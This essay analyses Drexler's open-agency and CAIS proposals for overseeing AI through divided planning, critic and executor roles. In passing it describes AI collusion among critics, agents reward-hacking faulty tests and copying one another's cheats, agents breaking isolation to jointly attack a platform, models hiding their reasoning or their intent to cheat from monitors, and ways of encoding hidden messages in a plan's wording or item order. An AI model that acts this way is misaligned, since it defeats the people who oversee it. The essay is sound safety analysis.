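A further commenter, who had already raised the point with Drexler in person, doubted that producing many plans and picking one contributes much. A plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes at the least. Each one takes time to read and think about, so the commenter took four billion as a generous limit on how many plans anyone could afford to consider. Choosing one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants, and

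log₂ 4,294,967,296 = 32 bits = 4 bytes.

A short plan of 4 kilobytes contains 32,000 bits. By this count, people determine a thousandth of the plan by choosing it, and the models determine the rest. Producing more plans hardly helps, because doubling the number adds only one bit. The charity's board conveys about 2.6 bits by choosing from its shortlist of six.

Schneier (2023), in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, described the same loss in politics, where citizens with detailed views on many issues choose between two candidates or parties, or at best five. He imagined AI systems taking in people's preferences directly, so that nobody has to fit them to the available options.

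An open agency already does some of this, because the charity writes its prompt before the models propose anything. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so two pages of instructions with 6,000 letters would hold about 6,000 bits, nearly 200 times as much as a choice among four billion plans. A precedent or a sketch adds more. In *Role architectures*, Drexler compares planning to image generation, in which a person supplies part of a picture and the model completes it. The sketch determines the general approach, and the model works out the details.

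Comparing 32 bits with the plan's full length also exaggerates how much information people need to supply. Most of a drug plan follows from chemistry, regulations, or wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as not poisoning patients. Perhaps ten yes-or-no questions remain after the prompt, such as whether to accept two doses instead of one if that halves the price, and ten bits would answer them.

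Choosing among finished plans is a laborious way for the board to convey even those ten bits. The board could answer ten yes-or-no questions quickly, but those questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the planners would need to write a plan for each set.

This supports the commenter's suggestion to show people two plans, ask which is better, and use the answer to produce the next two. Four billion plans make two billion pairs, so the answers could carry up to two billion bits. Giving that many answers would take about 38,000 years at ten minutes each, but the method also conveys more information at a practical scale. Someone who reads 200 plans in pairs can convey up to 100 bits, compared with 7.6 for picking the best of the 200. The true figure for pairs will be lower, because a person's earlier answers often make the later ones predictable.

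Feedback also makes up for the main weakness of prompts, which contain only what their writers thought of. The charity forgot about the malaria drugs, but a nurse who reads a draft in which clinics hand out the new tablet with malaria pills may see the problem at once. The planners would learn more from a one-line comment from her than from any ranking of the drafts. In Drexler's outline, feedback comes mainly from monitoring after the work has begun. The commenter would gather more of it before a plan is chosen, when changes are easiest to make.

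However, a choice that conveys only a few bits can still have high stakes. The board needs only one bit to refuse a plan that would test a new compound on prisoners. Selection is a poor way for people to explain what they want, but it can still be a good way to stop something terrible, provided that somebody notices the harmful detail in a long plan.

### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler renamed the model "agency architecture" and described four kinds of task: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing plans. The 2023 outline had included monitoring under control, mainly as a guide to revising plans. In 2025 oversight became a separate task for specialised AI systems, which monitor budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance and report to people. An overseer could report that the charity's trial had enrolled patients without their signed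 consent, which is a reason to stop even if the drug is working and the plan needs no revision.

Drexler also explicitly assigned the choice of plan to people and made the other roles competitive. Planners compete to write proposals and critiques, advisers compete to find problems, and executors compete to deliver reliable results on time and within budget. The charity can therefore replace an agent that does poor work. But an executor that competes on price and speed has a motive to hide a failed test, so the overseers need access to the laboratory's records as well as the executor's summary.

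Drexler wrote that the concept of open agency was so general and intuitive that "it shouldn't even need a name". A commenter in 2023 had made nearly the same point as a criticism, asking what the proposal added to giving an organisation AI tools. Another had compared it with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed areas of responsibility, work within a hierarchy and keep written records. The proposal is new mostly because it applies this kind of organisation to advanced AI, which many researchers had pictured as a single mind.

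*Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together 27 articles that Drexler wrote over two years. Claude summarised the core ideas, and Drexler steered the revisions and edited the result, a modest example of the division of labour he recommends. He describes an agency as an institution with planning teams, decision-makers and operational units. He says institutions keep people to their tasks through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without controlling their private thoughts. Institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything involved.

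The Moon landings are good evidence that dividing work among many people can make very large projects possible. They are weaker evidence that an open agency would be safe, because the engineers who reviewed the work were about as capable as those who did it. An agency of superintelligent systems would need other AI systems of similar ability as reviewers, and people would have to rely on those systems not to collude.

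In the 2026 essay, people use results to reconsider their goals as well as their methods. The charity might learn from its own fieldwork that malaria kills far more of its patients, and change its goal. This goes further than the 2025 version, where overseers' reports led to updated plans.

Drexler makes stronger claims in the 2026 essay than in the original 2023 post. In the post, he wrote that the open-agency view could "help to tame" the classic safety problems. In the essay, he writes that the corrigibility problem does not arise when plans include plans for revising plans, and that the apparent choice between limiting AI's capabilities and relying on its alignment "dissolves". He still counts reward hacking, deceptive alignment and human misuse as real risks, but calls them problems of engineering and governance.

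His evidence has not grown as much. He reports no trial of an agency on a large task, and his evidence is mainly that developers were already building AI systems from several components and using workflows focused on particular tasks. That trend suggests that the arrangement is useful, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would hold if the models in it had aims of their own, as the stronger claims require.

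### What Drexler kept and dropped

Much of the 2019 report is still recognisable in the open agency model, including the bounded tasks, the generate-and-test design of chapter 26 and the strategic decisions that chapter 27 left to senior people. Drexler left those decisions to people because, he reasoned, an AI system able to make excellent decisions could offer them excellent options. In chapter 28, he argued that people could automate medical research without giving any AI system a definition of human welfare. Likewise, the charity has to say what it wants from one tablet, but its prompt doesn't need to cover the rest of human welfare.

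That chapter also had a wider idea of oversight. Its overseers were citizens' groups, regulatory agencies and legislatures, all outside the research organisation. In Drexler's 2025 version, the overseers are AI systems that report to people, but he does not say which ones. If the AI systems report only to the managers whose plan they are checking, a regulator may never hear about the missing consent forms.

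Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in *My agents are working. Are yours?* with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services rather than an inscrutable independent agent. This praise fits the 2019 report better than the open agency, because Drexler has since given up one of the report's main ideas about how such services would fit together.

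In chapter 39, Drexler treats every possible task as a point in a space of many dimensions, with similar tasks close together. Each AI service covers a region of this space, like a tile, and more general services cover larger regions. A computer turns each request into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and looks for services with similar vectors. Drexler cites an algorithm that Alibaba was using to recommend products, which could find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. If a request falls in a gap that no service covers, it goes to a slower service that builds new services.

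Under this scheme, the charity's request for a liver test would go to whichever service matched it best. In an open agency, an agent runs the test because the approved plan assigns it the job, a budget and someone to report to. Drexler later described the tiled arrangement as relatively flat and said more stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice. General models had also removed much of the need for tiling. Matching by similarity could still be useful within a task, for example when an executor is choosing a software tool.

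The February 2023 post also leaves out the service that develops new services, which was the most important one in the 2019 report. One commenter asked Drexler where an open agency gets its capabilities. His outline assumes that capable models already exist and explains how to use them on a large project. Because an open agency has no service for extending itself, it is only as general as the models that fill its roles.

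## Can untrusted AI systems check one another?

People who cannot fully check an open agency's plans have to rely on its AI critics, but they have no more reason to trust the critics than the planners. The planners and critics might even collude to deceive them.

Drexler argues in chapter 20 of the 2019 report that a group of AI systems can be trustworthy even if no single member is. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

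### What makes collusion difficult

Chapter 20 is about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle with its own aims might give a deceptive answer, and the oracles asked to check it might back it up. Drexler accepts, for the sake of argument, that every oracle may have a motive to do this. He assumes that developers can control what information each one receives, and compares conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it. The 2019 list has five pairs of conditions, and his later versions add communication.

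| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why developers might want the disruptive version anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several proposers produce better answers |
| Defectors | Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any one of several critics can catch a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
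| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to everyone | One-off, and mostly hidden | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Many lack important facts | Each system needs only the facts for its task |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information flows through a few set channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |

Suppose the charity's planner hides evidence that its worm drug damages the liver. If 20 critics read the plan and a single objection can stop it, the planner needs all 20 to keep quiet. If the board decides by majority vote instead, the planner needs only 11 to keep quiet.

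But if any critic can stop a plan, many sound plans will be blocked. If 20 critics each wrongly object to 5% of sound plans, independently of one another, together they will block 64% of them. The board therefore has to judge whether an objection is correct. It can do this easily when the critic points to a page of liver results, but will struggle when the objection rests on biology that nobody on the board understands.

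The last column of the table gives Drexler's argument that safety would take little extra effort, which holds up less well today than the rest of the table. When one general model fills many roles, the systems share a history, and agents that keep notes between sessions no longer start each task without memory. Developers can still choose conditions that disrupt collusion, but they now have to do so deliberately.

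### Would smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Drexler posted a longer version of the argument online in 2022, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, replied to it. He imagined 20 systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they betrayed one another. He thought it was hubris for people to believe they could get such systems to choose betrayal. The systems might not need to exchange messages, because each could simulate the kinds of system the others might be and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

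In a footnote to chapter 20, Drexler had considered a similar worst case, in which every superintelligent system works out that others like it exist and reasons its way to colluding with them. He replied that systems this clever would also work out that they were surrounded by systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors with opposed jobs, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

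In 2022 Drexler asked Yudkowsky to state his assumptions explicitly, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had asked others to do, and said that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that developers could find one such set with current training methods. He found it more plausible that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could achieve with them.

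The two men were partly answering different questions. Drexler wanted to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, which requires only one workable arrangement. But a developer needs to know whether a particular set of systems will collude. One commenter raised this objection, and Drexler agreed that developers have to weigh how likely each approach is to succeed.

An invented game shows what the answer depends on. A critic that conceals a flaw gains 100 points if all the other critics conceal it too, and loses 100 if any of them reports it. A critic that reports the flaw gets 1 point. If P is the probability that all the others stay silent, silence earns on average

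100 × P − 100 × (1 − P) = 200P − 100,

which is more than 1 only if P is above 0.505. Now suppose there are n critics and each of the others independently stays silent with probability p, so that P = pⁿ⁻¹. With two critics, each needs to be only 50.5% sure of the other. With 20, each needs to be 96.5% sure of every other critic, and with 100 the figure is 99.3%.

Davidad took a middle position that fits these numbers. He found Drexler's case convincing, but thought it required careful design and large groups. He agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate between two AI systems, collusion becomes almost certain as the systems grow more capable. His own architecture also uses mathematical checks that are correct whether or not the systems searching for answers are honest.

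Yudkowsky would presumably reject the assumption that the critics decide independently. If they all reason alike, a critic that decides to stay silent can infer that the others have decided the same, and P is close to 1 however many critics there are. A larger reward also makes collusion easier. If successful collusion is worth 10,000 points instead of 100, each of the 20 critics needs to be only 78% sure that each of the others will stay silent.

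A system trying to control the future might gain enough from collusion to hide a flaw it finds, while a system whose only goal is to finish its review would gain nothing by hiding it. The deepest disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky is over this distinction. Yudkowsky was thinking of minds with lasting goals, whereas Drexler said that intelligence is a property, like skill at prediction, and preferred to speak of systems that perform tasks "at a superintelligent level". If developers can build superhuman critics with no goals beyond the task, those critics will have little reason to collude. If training tends to produce lasting goals, preventing collusion will depend mostly on using many systems and restricting their information.

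Giving the systems opposed goals helps less than it seems to. One commenter argued that two AI systems that each aim to control the universe are natural enemies. Another replied that both would still prefer an even chance of controlling it to letting people switch them off, so they would cooperate until people were no longer a threat. The reply seems right, since a system that is switched off has no chance at all. A critic whose only goal is to find faults in the planner's work would be safer, but Yudkowsky doubted that developers had nearly enough control over an AI system's goals to build one.

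Copies of one model are the hardest case. When a commenter raised it, Drexler said that people should sometimes treat any number of copies as a single source of information. He also suggested denying copies a shared clock so they cannot coordinate their timing. Another of his suggestions was to rerun a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves when the questions change. For example, people might give an AI critic the same drug plan 50 times with different liver results. If it approves the plan regardless of the results, something is wrong with the critic.

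Yudkowsky also objected that systems that look for deception in one another have to think about minds and lies. He thought it less dangerous to build one system that thinks only about its engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. This option is largely unavailable for critics built on language models, because their training has already covered deception.

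### Five critics with a shared blind spot

Critics can also fail together without colluding. Suppose five critics each catch 70% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%.

Five critics that each catch 70% of flaws, and whose misses are independent, would together miss two or three flaws in 1,000. If the critics still catch 70% each but share a blind spot that covers 10% of flaws, they would together miss about 100 in 1,000, roughly 40 times as many. Nearly all of these would be in the blind spot, because each critic catches 78% of the flaws outside it and almost nothing there gets past all five. Each critic would still look just as good when tested alone.

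Adding more critics of the same kind barely helps. Ten critics with this blind spot still miss one flaw in ten, whereas ten independent critics would miss about six in a million. Adding one new critic that catches 70% of the flaws in the blind spot would cut the miss rate to about 3%.

The problem is worse if the planner has the same blind spot. Suppose the planner reviews its own draft first and, like the critics, catches 70% of the flaws. It removes 700 of the 1,000, all of them outside the blind spot. The critics then receive the remaining 300 and miss the 100 in the blind spot, a third of the flaws they receive.

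### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

The 10% in this example is invented, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real models make the same mistakes. For questions that two models had both answered wrongly, it reports how often they picked the same wrong answer. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed about 60% of the time, while models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

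Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A charity that buys its critics from five companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

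These figures do not measure how often a whole panel of critics would miss a flaw, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. The researchers also point out that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent models might choose the same ones. For the charity, though, a mistake that every critic tends to make is a shared blind spot, whatever its cause.

A hiring simulation in the same paper is closer to the case of the five critics. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which used one of the models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interview from any firm. With the language models, about 20% got none. Part of this difference is legitimate,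 because some applicants were unsuitable. But when one model underrates an applicant, the others may well do the same.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are both good. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An older measure subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that was possible:

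similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues improved the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model assigns to every option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

The researchers then asked nine models to judge written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although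 the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. This is a problem for any agency whose critics rank plans, since a critic may rank a plan first because a similar model wrote it.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, critics will become less independent as they become more capable, even though Drexler's argument depends most on their independence when they are highly capable.

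Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and gave every model the same task. Drexler wants critics with different information and opposed objectives. Two copies of one model might find different faults if one reads the laboratory records and the other the budget. The studies don't show how much such differences would help, but they do show that using several companies' models is not enough.

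In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that groups whose members use different methods, and are only loosely connected, are less likely to settle on the wrong answer too early. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid for decades after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo expect diversity to help AI systems in the same way, but add that current multi-agent systems do not fully provide it. Their argument supports Drexler's advice to limit communication, for a reason unrelated to preventing collusion.

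### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that have no plan to deceive anyone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

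When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in a team's first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

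The agents had made no agreement and had no common aim to protect, so this is not collusion in Drexler's sense. It is still a problem for his argument, which assumes that each system weighs the risk of getting caught. Many of these agents seem to have taken the "accepted" label as permission. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

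The results for critics are mixed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer running the same model as the workers decided which submissions to accept, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model can critique its own copies well, at least when the cheating is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the workers that saw them went on to cheat. The reviewer could keep bad work out of the final product without stopping the cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

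Drexler expected a single honest critic to be able to ruin a deception. In Vaid's experiments, this depended on when and where the critic spoke. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a similar experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had not. An honest agent's note in the record, rather than in the chat, made almost no difference. To benefit from honest critics, an agency has to hear them before it approves the work.

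Other results support Drexler's conditions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Starting each task without memory, as Drexler recommended, removed most of the effect.

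Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours but no labels showed which work had been accepted. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The size of the networks did not prevent the spread, because an agent needed only a neighbour's example. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12% instead of 30%.

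Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't settle which company's models are safest. Vaid's evidence is also limited to programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

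Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to make an unproven statement count as proved. The system automatically put accepted proofs into a shared library, so other agents that searched it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead. The library was meant to help the agents learn from one another, and an open agency might want one for the same reason.

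Restricting communication is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the restrictions hold. In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on OpenAI agents that had jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, put the number of these agents at about 1,200.

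The incident counts against the assumption in chapter 20 that developers can control what reaches each system. It is also relevant to the hope that someone in a large group will defect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report the others or stop them. This may be because agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined were not a random sample. No one had assigned these agents to check one another, either. The incident is therefore better evidence about isolation than about critics with opposed objectives, which Drexler relies on just as heavily.

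### A system of well-behaved parts

Even if every critic is honest and independent, the agency as a whole can still go wrong. The commenter on Drexler's open agency post who worried about ever larger budgets made this point. Another commenter answered that models are under pressure not to deceive, because each deception leaves a record in the logs and people will stop using a model that they catch lying. The first replied that the objection already assumed that both the agents and the people were honest, and that it concerned the alignment of the overall system.

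Suppose the charity's board is tired of delays and each year replaces the critic that objected most often. Over time, the critics find fewer flaws, but each still reports what it finds, so the logs contain no deception to discover. If the share of flaws that each critic catches falls from 70% to 50%, five independent critics will miss 3.1% of flaws instead of 0.24%, about 13 times as many.

The tropisms, or tendencies, that Drexler described in chapter 19 include survival as well as gaining resources, because useful services are not discarded. He denied that these tendencies amount to a "superintelligent will", any more than an ecosystem has a will. The distinction is fair, but a system can do damage without a will, as when a corporation whose staff are individually decent defends a harmful business. Drexler warned in chapter 21 that autonomous corporations maximising profit without constraint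 could create enormous risks, and in chapter 14 he left for further study the question of what conditions would keep a whole system from behaving like an agent.

Some of the measures against collusion make drift harder to notice. A critic that starts afresh with every plan, and sees only the facts it needs, can't tell that the board now approves plans it would have refused three years ago. Someone has to keep a long-term record of the board's decisions, and their job should not depend on the agency's growth. An outside regulator could do this.

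The charity could also secretly mix plans with known faults into the real ones every year. This would show whether its critics were getting worse and how often they all missed the same fault, which testing a single critic can't reveal. But people can only plant faults they know about. If the critics learned their biology from the same literature as the people who test them, both may overlook the same danger.

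## Do written plans show what an AI system is doing?

A board that doubts its AI critics can still read the plan. The charity's plan lists the compounds to test, the laboratory, the dates and the costs, along with the planner's reasons for recommending them. Its usefulness to the board depends on whether it is readable, complete and faithful.

| Property | Meaning for the worm drug | Example of failure |
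|---|---|---|
| Readable | People can understand what passes between planner, critics and executor | The planner sends the executor a string of numbers that only another model can interpret |
| Complete | The plan covers everything the agency will do and every important effect the planner expects | The planner expects liver damage and leaves it out |
| Faithful | The stated reasons are the ones that led to the choice | The planner picks a compound because the prompt happened to mention it, then cites its low price |

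A plan in clear English can still omit the liver damage, and even a plan that lists every action can give invented reasons for them. Omissions are easier to catch because the board can compare the plan with the laboratory's records, whereas the real reasons are inside a neural network. A false reason may do little harm to this decision, since the board can check for itself whether the compound is cheap. It does more harm when the board uses the reasons to predict what the planner will recommend next.

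### What Drexler claimed

The restrictions that Drexler describes in chapter 9 of the 2019 report limit what passes between components, and they work whether or not anyone can decode the messages. He did not even claim that the messages are readable.

He also suggested two ways to learn more about an opaque component. One is to train another network to extract a particular kind of information from the component's internal representations. If that network can recover facts about liver damage, the representations must contain them. If it can't, they probably don't, but Drexler excluded representations that are "adversarially opaque", which may include those of a planner that is hiding something from the board.

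The other way is to give a component an outside resource, such as a physics simulator. If developers also train the component to economise, it should use the simulator instead of learning to do the same work itself, and people can see when it uses the simulator. This works less well for a general-purpose model, which has usually learned a lot before anyone connects it to the simulator.

Drexler went further in the 2023 open agency post, where he described plans as "externalized and interpretable". One writer guessed that "open" refers to this. In a footnote, Drexler added that other components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". The first requirement is a reason to expect plans to be partly complete, but Drexler did not claim that they are faithful.

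### Why an executor needs an explicit plan

Splitting planning from execution makes the planner write down some information that a unitary agent could keep in its activations, the temporary numbers inside a network as it runs. The executor starts without the planner's private knowledge, so if the charity wants each compound tested at two doses, the planner has to write down the doses, or the executor will have to guess or ask.

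But the executor can do its job without knowing why the planner chose these 2,000 compounds, or that the planner expects three of them to be poisonous. The need for explicit instructions therefore does little to reveal purposes and side effects, which the board most needs to know about. The board could also ask the planner for predictions. If the planner forecasts damage to 5% of liver cells and the laboratory finds 40%, the board has reason to question the planner's other forecasts.

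A plan can also be explicit without being readable by people. A commenter under the open agency post argued that plans would be visible because one AI system has to describe the work to another in an interpretable format, but accepted that plans for medical nanomachines might run to terabytes of machine instructions that only other AI systems could check. In that case, people would again be relying on their AI critics.

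A plan written in plain English can carry a hidden message. Suppose a plan has 200 sentences and the planner can word each of them in two equally natural ways. Each choice can encode one bit, so the wording can carry 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary computer text, which is enough for "skip the last liver test". If the planner and executor are copies of one model, they might arrive at the same code without exchanging messages about it.

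The charity could have a different model rewrite each plan before the executor sees it. This would scramble a code based on wording, but the planner could use the order of the compounds instead. A list of 2,000 items has 2,000! possible orders, and

log₂(2,000!) ≈ 19,000 bits,

nearly 100 times as much as the wording carried. Sorting the list alphabetically removes that channel. The lesson for designers is that a restricted format, with as few arbitrary choices as possible, makes a plan safer than free prose does, though it also leaves less room to explain anything unusual.

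### How often models mention what influenced them

The best evidence on faithfulness comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

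On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following hints to wrong answers earned reward. The models followed the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

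These figures show how little the board learns when an explanation contains nothing suspicious. Suppose a stray remark in the prompt influenced half of the charity's draft plans, and planners admit such an influence 25% of the time and never invent one. If a plan doesn't mention the remark, the probability that the remark influenced it is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

Before reading the explanation, the board would have said 0.5. An admission, by contrast, would settle the matter.

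The hints in these experiments were easy to use, since a model can copy an answer without written reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that it matters a great deal whether a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer or merely uses it to justify one. When they made the bad behaviour harder, models had to work through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

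For the charity, this suggests that the board's monitors are more likely to catch elaborate schemes than simple biases by reading what the planner writes. A planner would struggle to plot a six-year fraud without writing anything down, but it could favour one supplier without mentioning it. This also suggests that the monitors should read the planner's working notes as well as the finished plan, which can omit the planner's reasoning. Reading will protect the charity less if models learn to do longer calculations without writing them down.

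Training can also make explanations less useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and keep cheating. This complicates Drexler's advice that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting one bad explanation does no harm, but if developers train planners on which explanations critics accept, the planners may learn to write acceptable explanations instead of faithful ones. Competition between planners could have a similar effect, since developers would keep the planners whose plans critics accept.

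These experiments all used models that were old by late 2026 and mostly tested them on quiz questions or programming tasks, so the percentages may not apply to current planners. The problem with training on explanations applies more widely, because it comes from what developers reward.

### Small specialists that talk in English

If a model's written reasons can be unfaithful, designers can try to move more of the actual work to where people can see it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats open agency as one such route to transparency, in which developers use parts that may themselves be opaque to build an agent with readable reasoning.

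A forum writer proposed a simple version in 2023 and credited CAIS in the title as the inspiration. The proposal was to ban language models larger than the biggest of the day, build human-level specialist models below that limit, and have them communicate in natural language. Together the models might become superhuman, but people could read their messages and intervene. For instance, a biology model might send a chemistry model a request for a compound, and a person could block the request.

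People would see the conversation but not the reasoning inside each specialist. A commenter objected that the proposal assumed language models use words as people do. The writer conceded that the proposal did not deal with deception or hidden messages, but thought understanding even the surface meaning would be a major improvement over understanding almost nothing. The writer also argued that a hidden message must be much smaller than the text around it, and that a chemistry model would not know the tricks a computer-science model might invent.

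The size argument is only somewhat reassuring, since 25 characters are enough to cancel a test. The argument from ignorance is better, but it requires developers to keep knowledge about hidden messages out of most specialists' training data, and fine-tuning a general model on chemistry would not do that.

Another objection was that the size limit might make each specialist harder to inspect, because small networks may have to store more concepts in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Others asked how a law would define a language model and punish violators. The writer had called the idea a rough sketch. Developers went on to build much larger general models.

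### Cognitive Emulation

A more ambitious attempt came from Conjecture, a London AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that would solve problems by the same steps as people. The standard example is a program that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would build the reasoning out of steps they understand, instead of asking an opaque model to explain itself. If this worked, the visible steps would be faithful, because the system would reach its answer by following them.

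The company used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers write "unsafe" around code that lacks the usual memory-safety guarantees, so that inspectors know where to look.

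Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the parts somewhat more clearly. In its design, developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly and combine them with ordinary software in workflows that people can read and edit. A larger system, with a person involved, builds new modules for new tasks. This design closely resembles the one in the 2019 report, which also includes a service that develops other services.

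Suppose the charity uses such a workflow to choose a compound. Ordinary software removes compounds that cost too much, a database supplies past liver results, and a small language model classifies those results as worrying or not. The charity can see the order of the steps and change the price limit, but it can't see how the model classifies the liver results, which may determine the final choice. Marking that step as Magic usefully shows the board which part of the process it doesn't understand, but doesn't explain how that part works.

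Conjecture noted that people don't fully understand human intuition either, so copying human reasoning would not remove all the Magic. It therefore proposed limiting the systems to roughly human abilities, where people have long experience of what goes wrong. As a test, the systems should be able to replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower path to general AI. It also noted that the chess program AlphaZero, which taught itself, is far stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work.

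The evidence that Conjecture's ideas descend from CAIS is weak, though the two are similar. Conjecture named the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research company Ought and several others as sources of similar ideas, but not Drexler. Its post appeared three days after Drexler's open agency post, and a commenter noticed how similar the posts were. They more likely drew on the same discussions than on each other.

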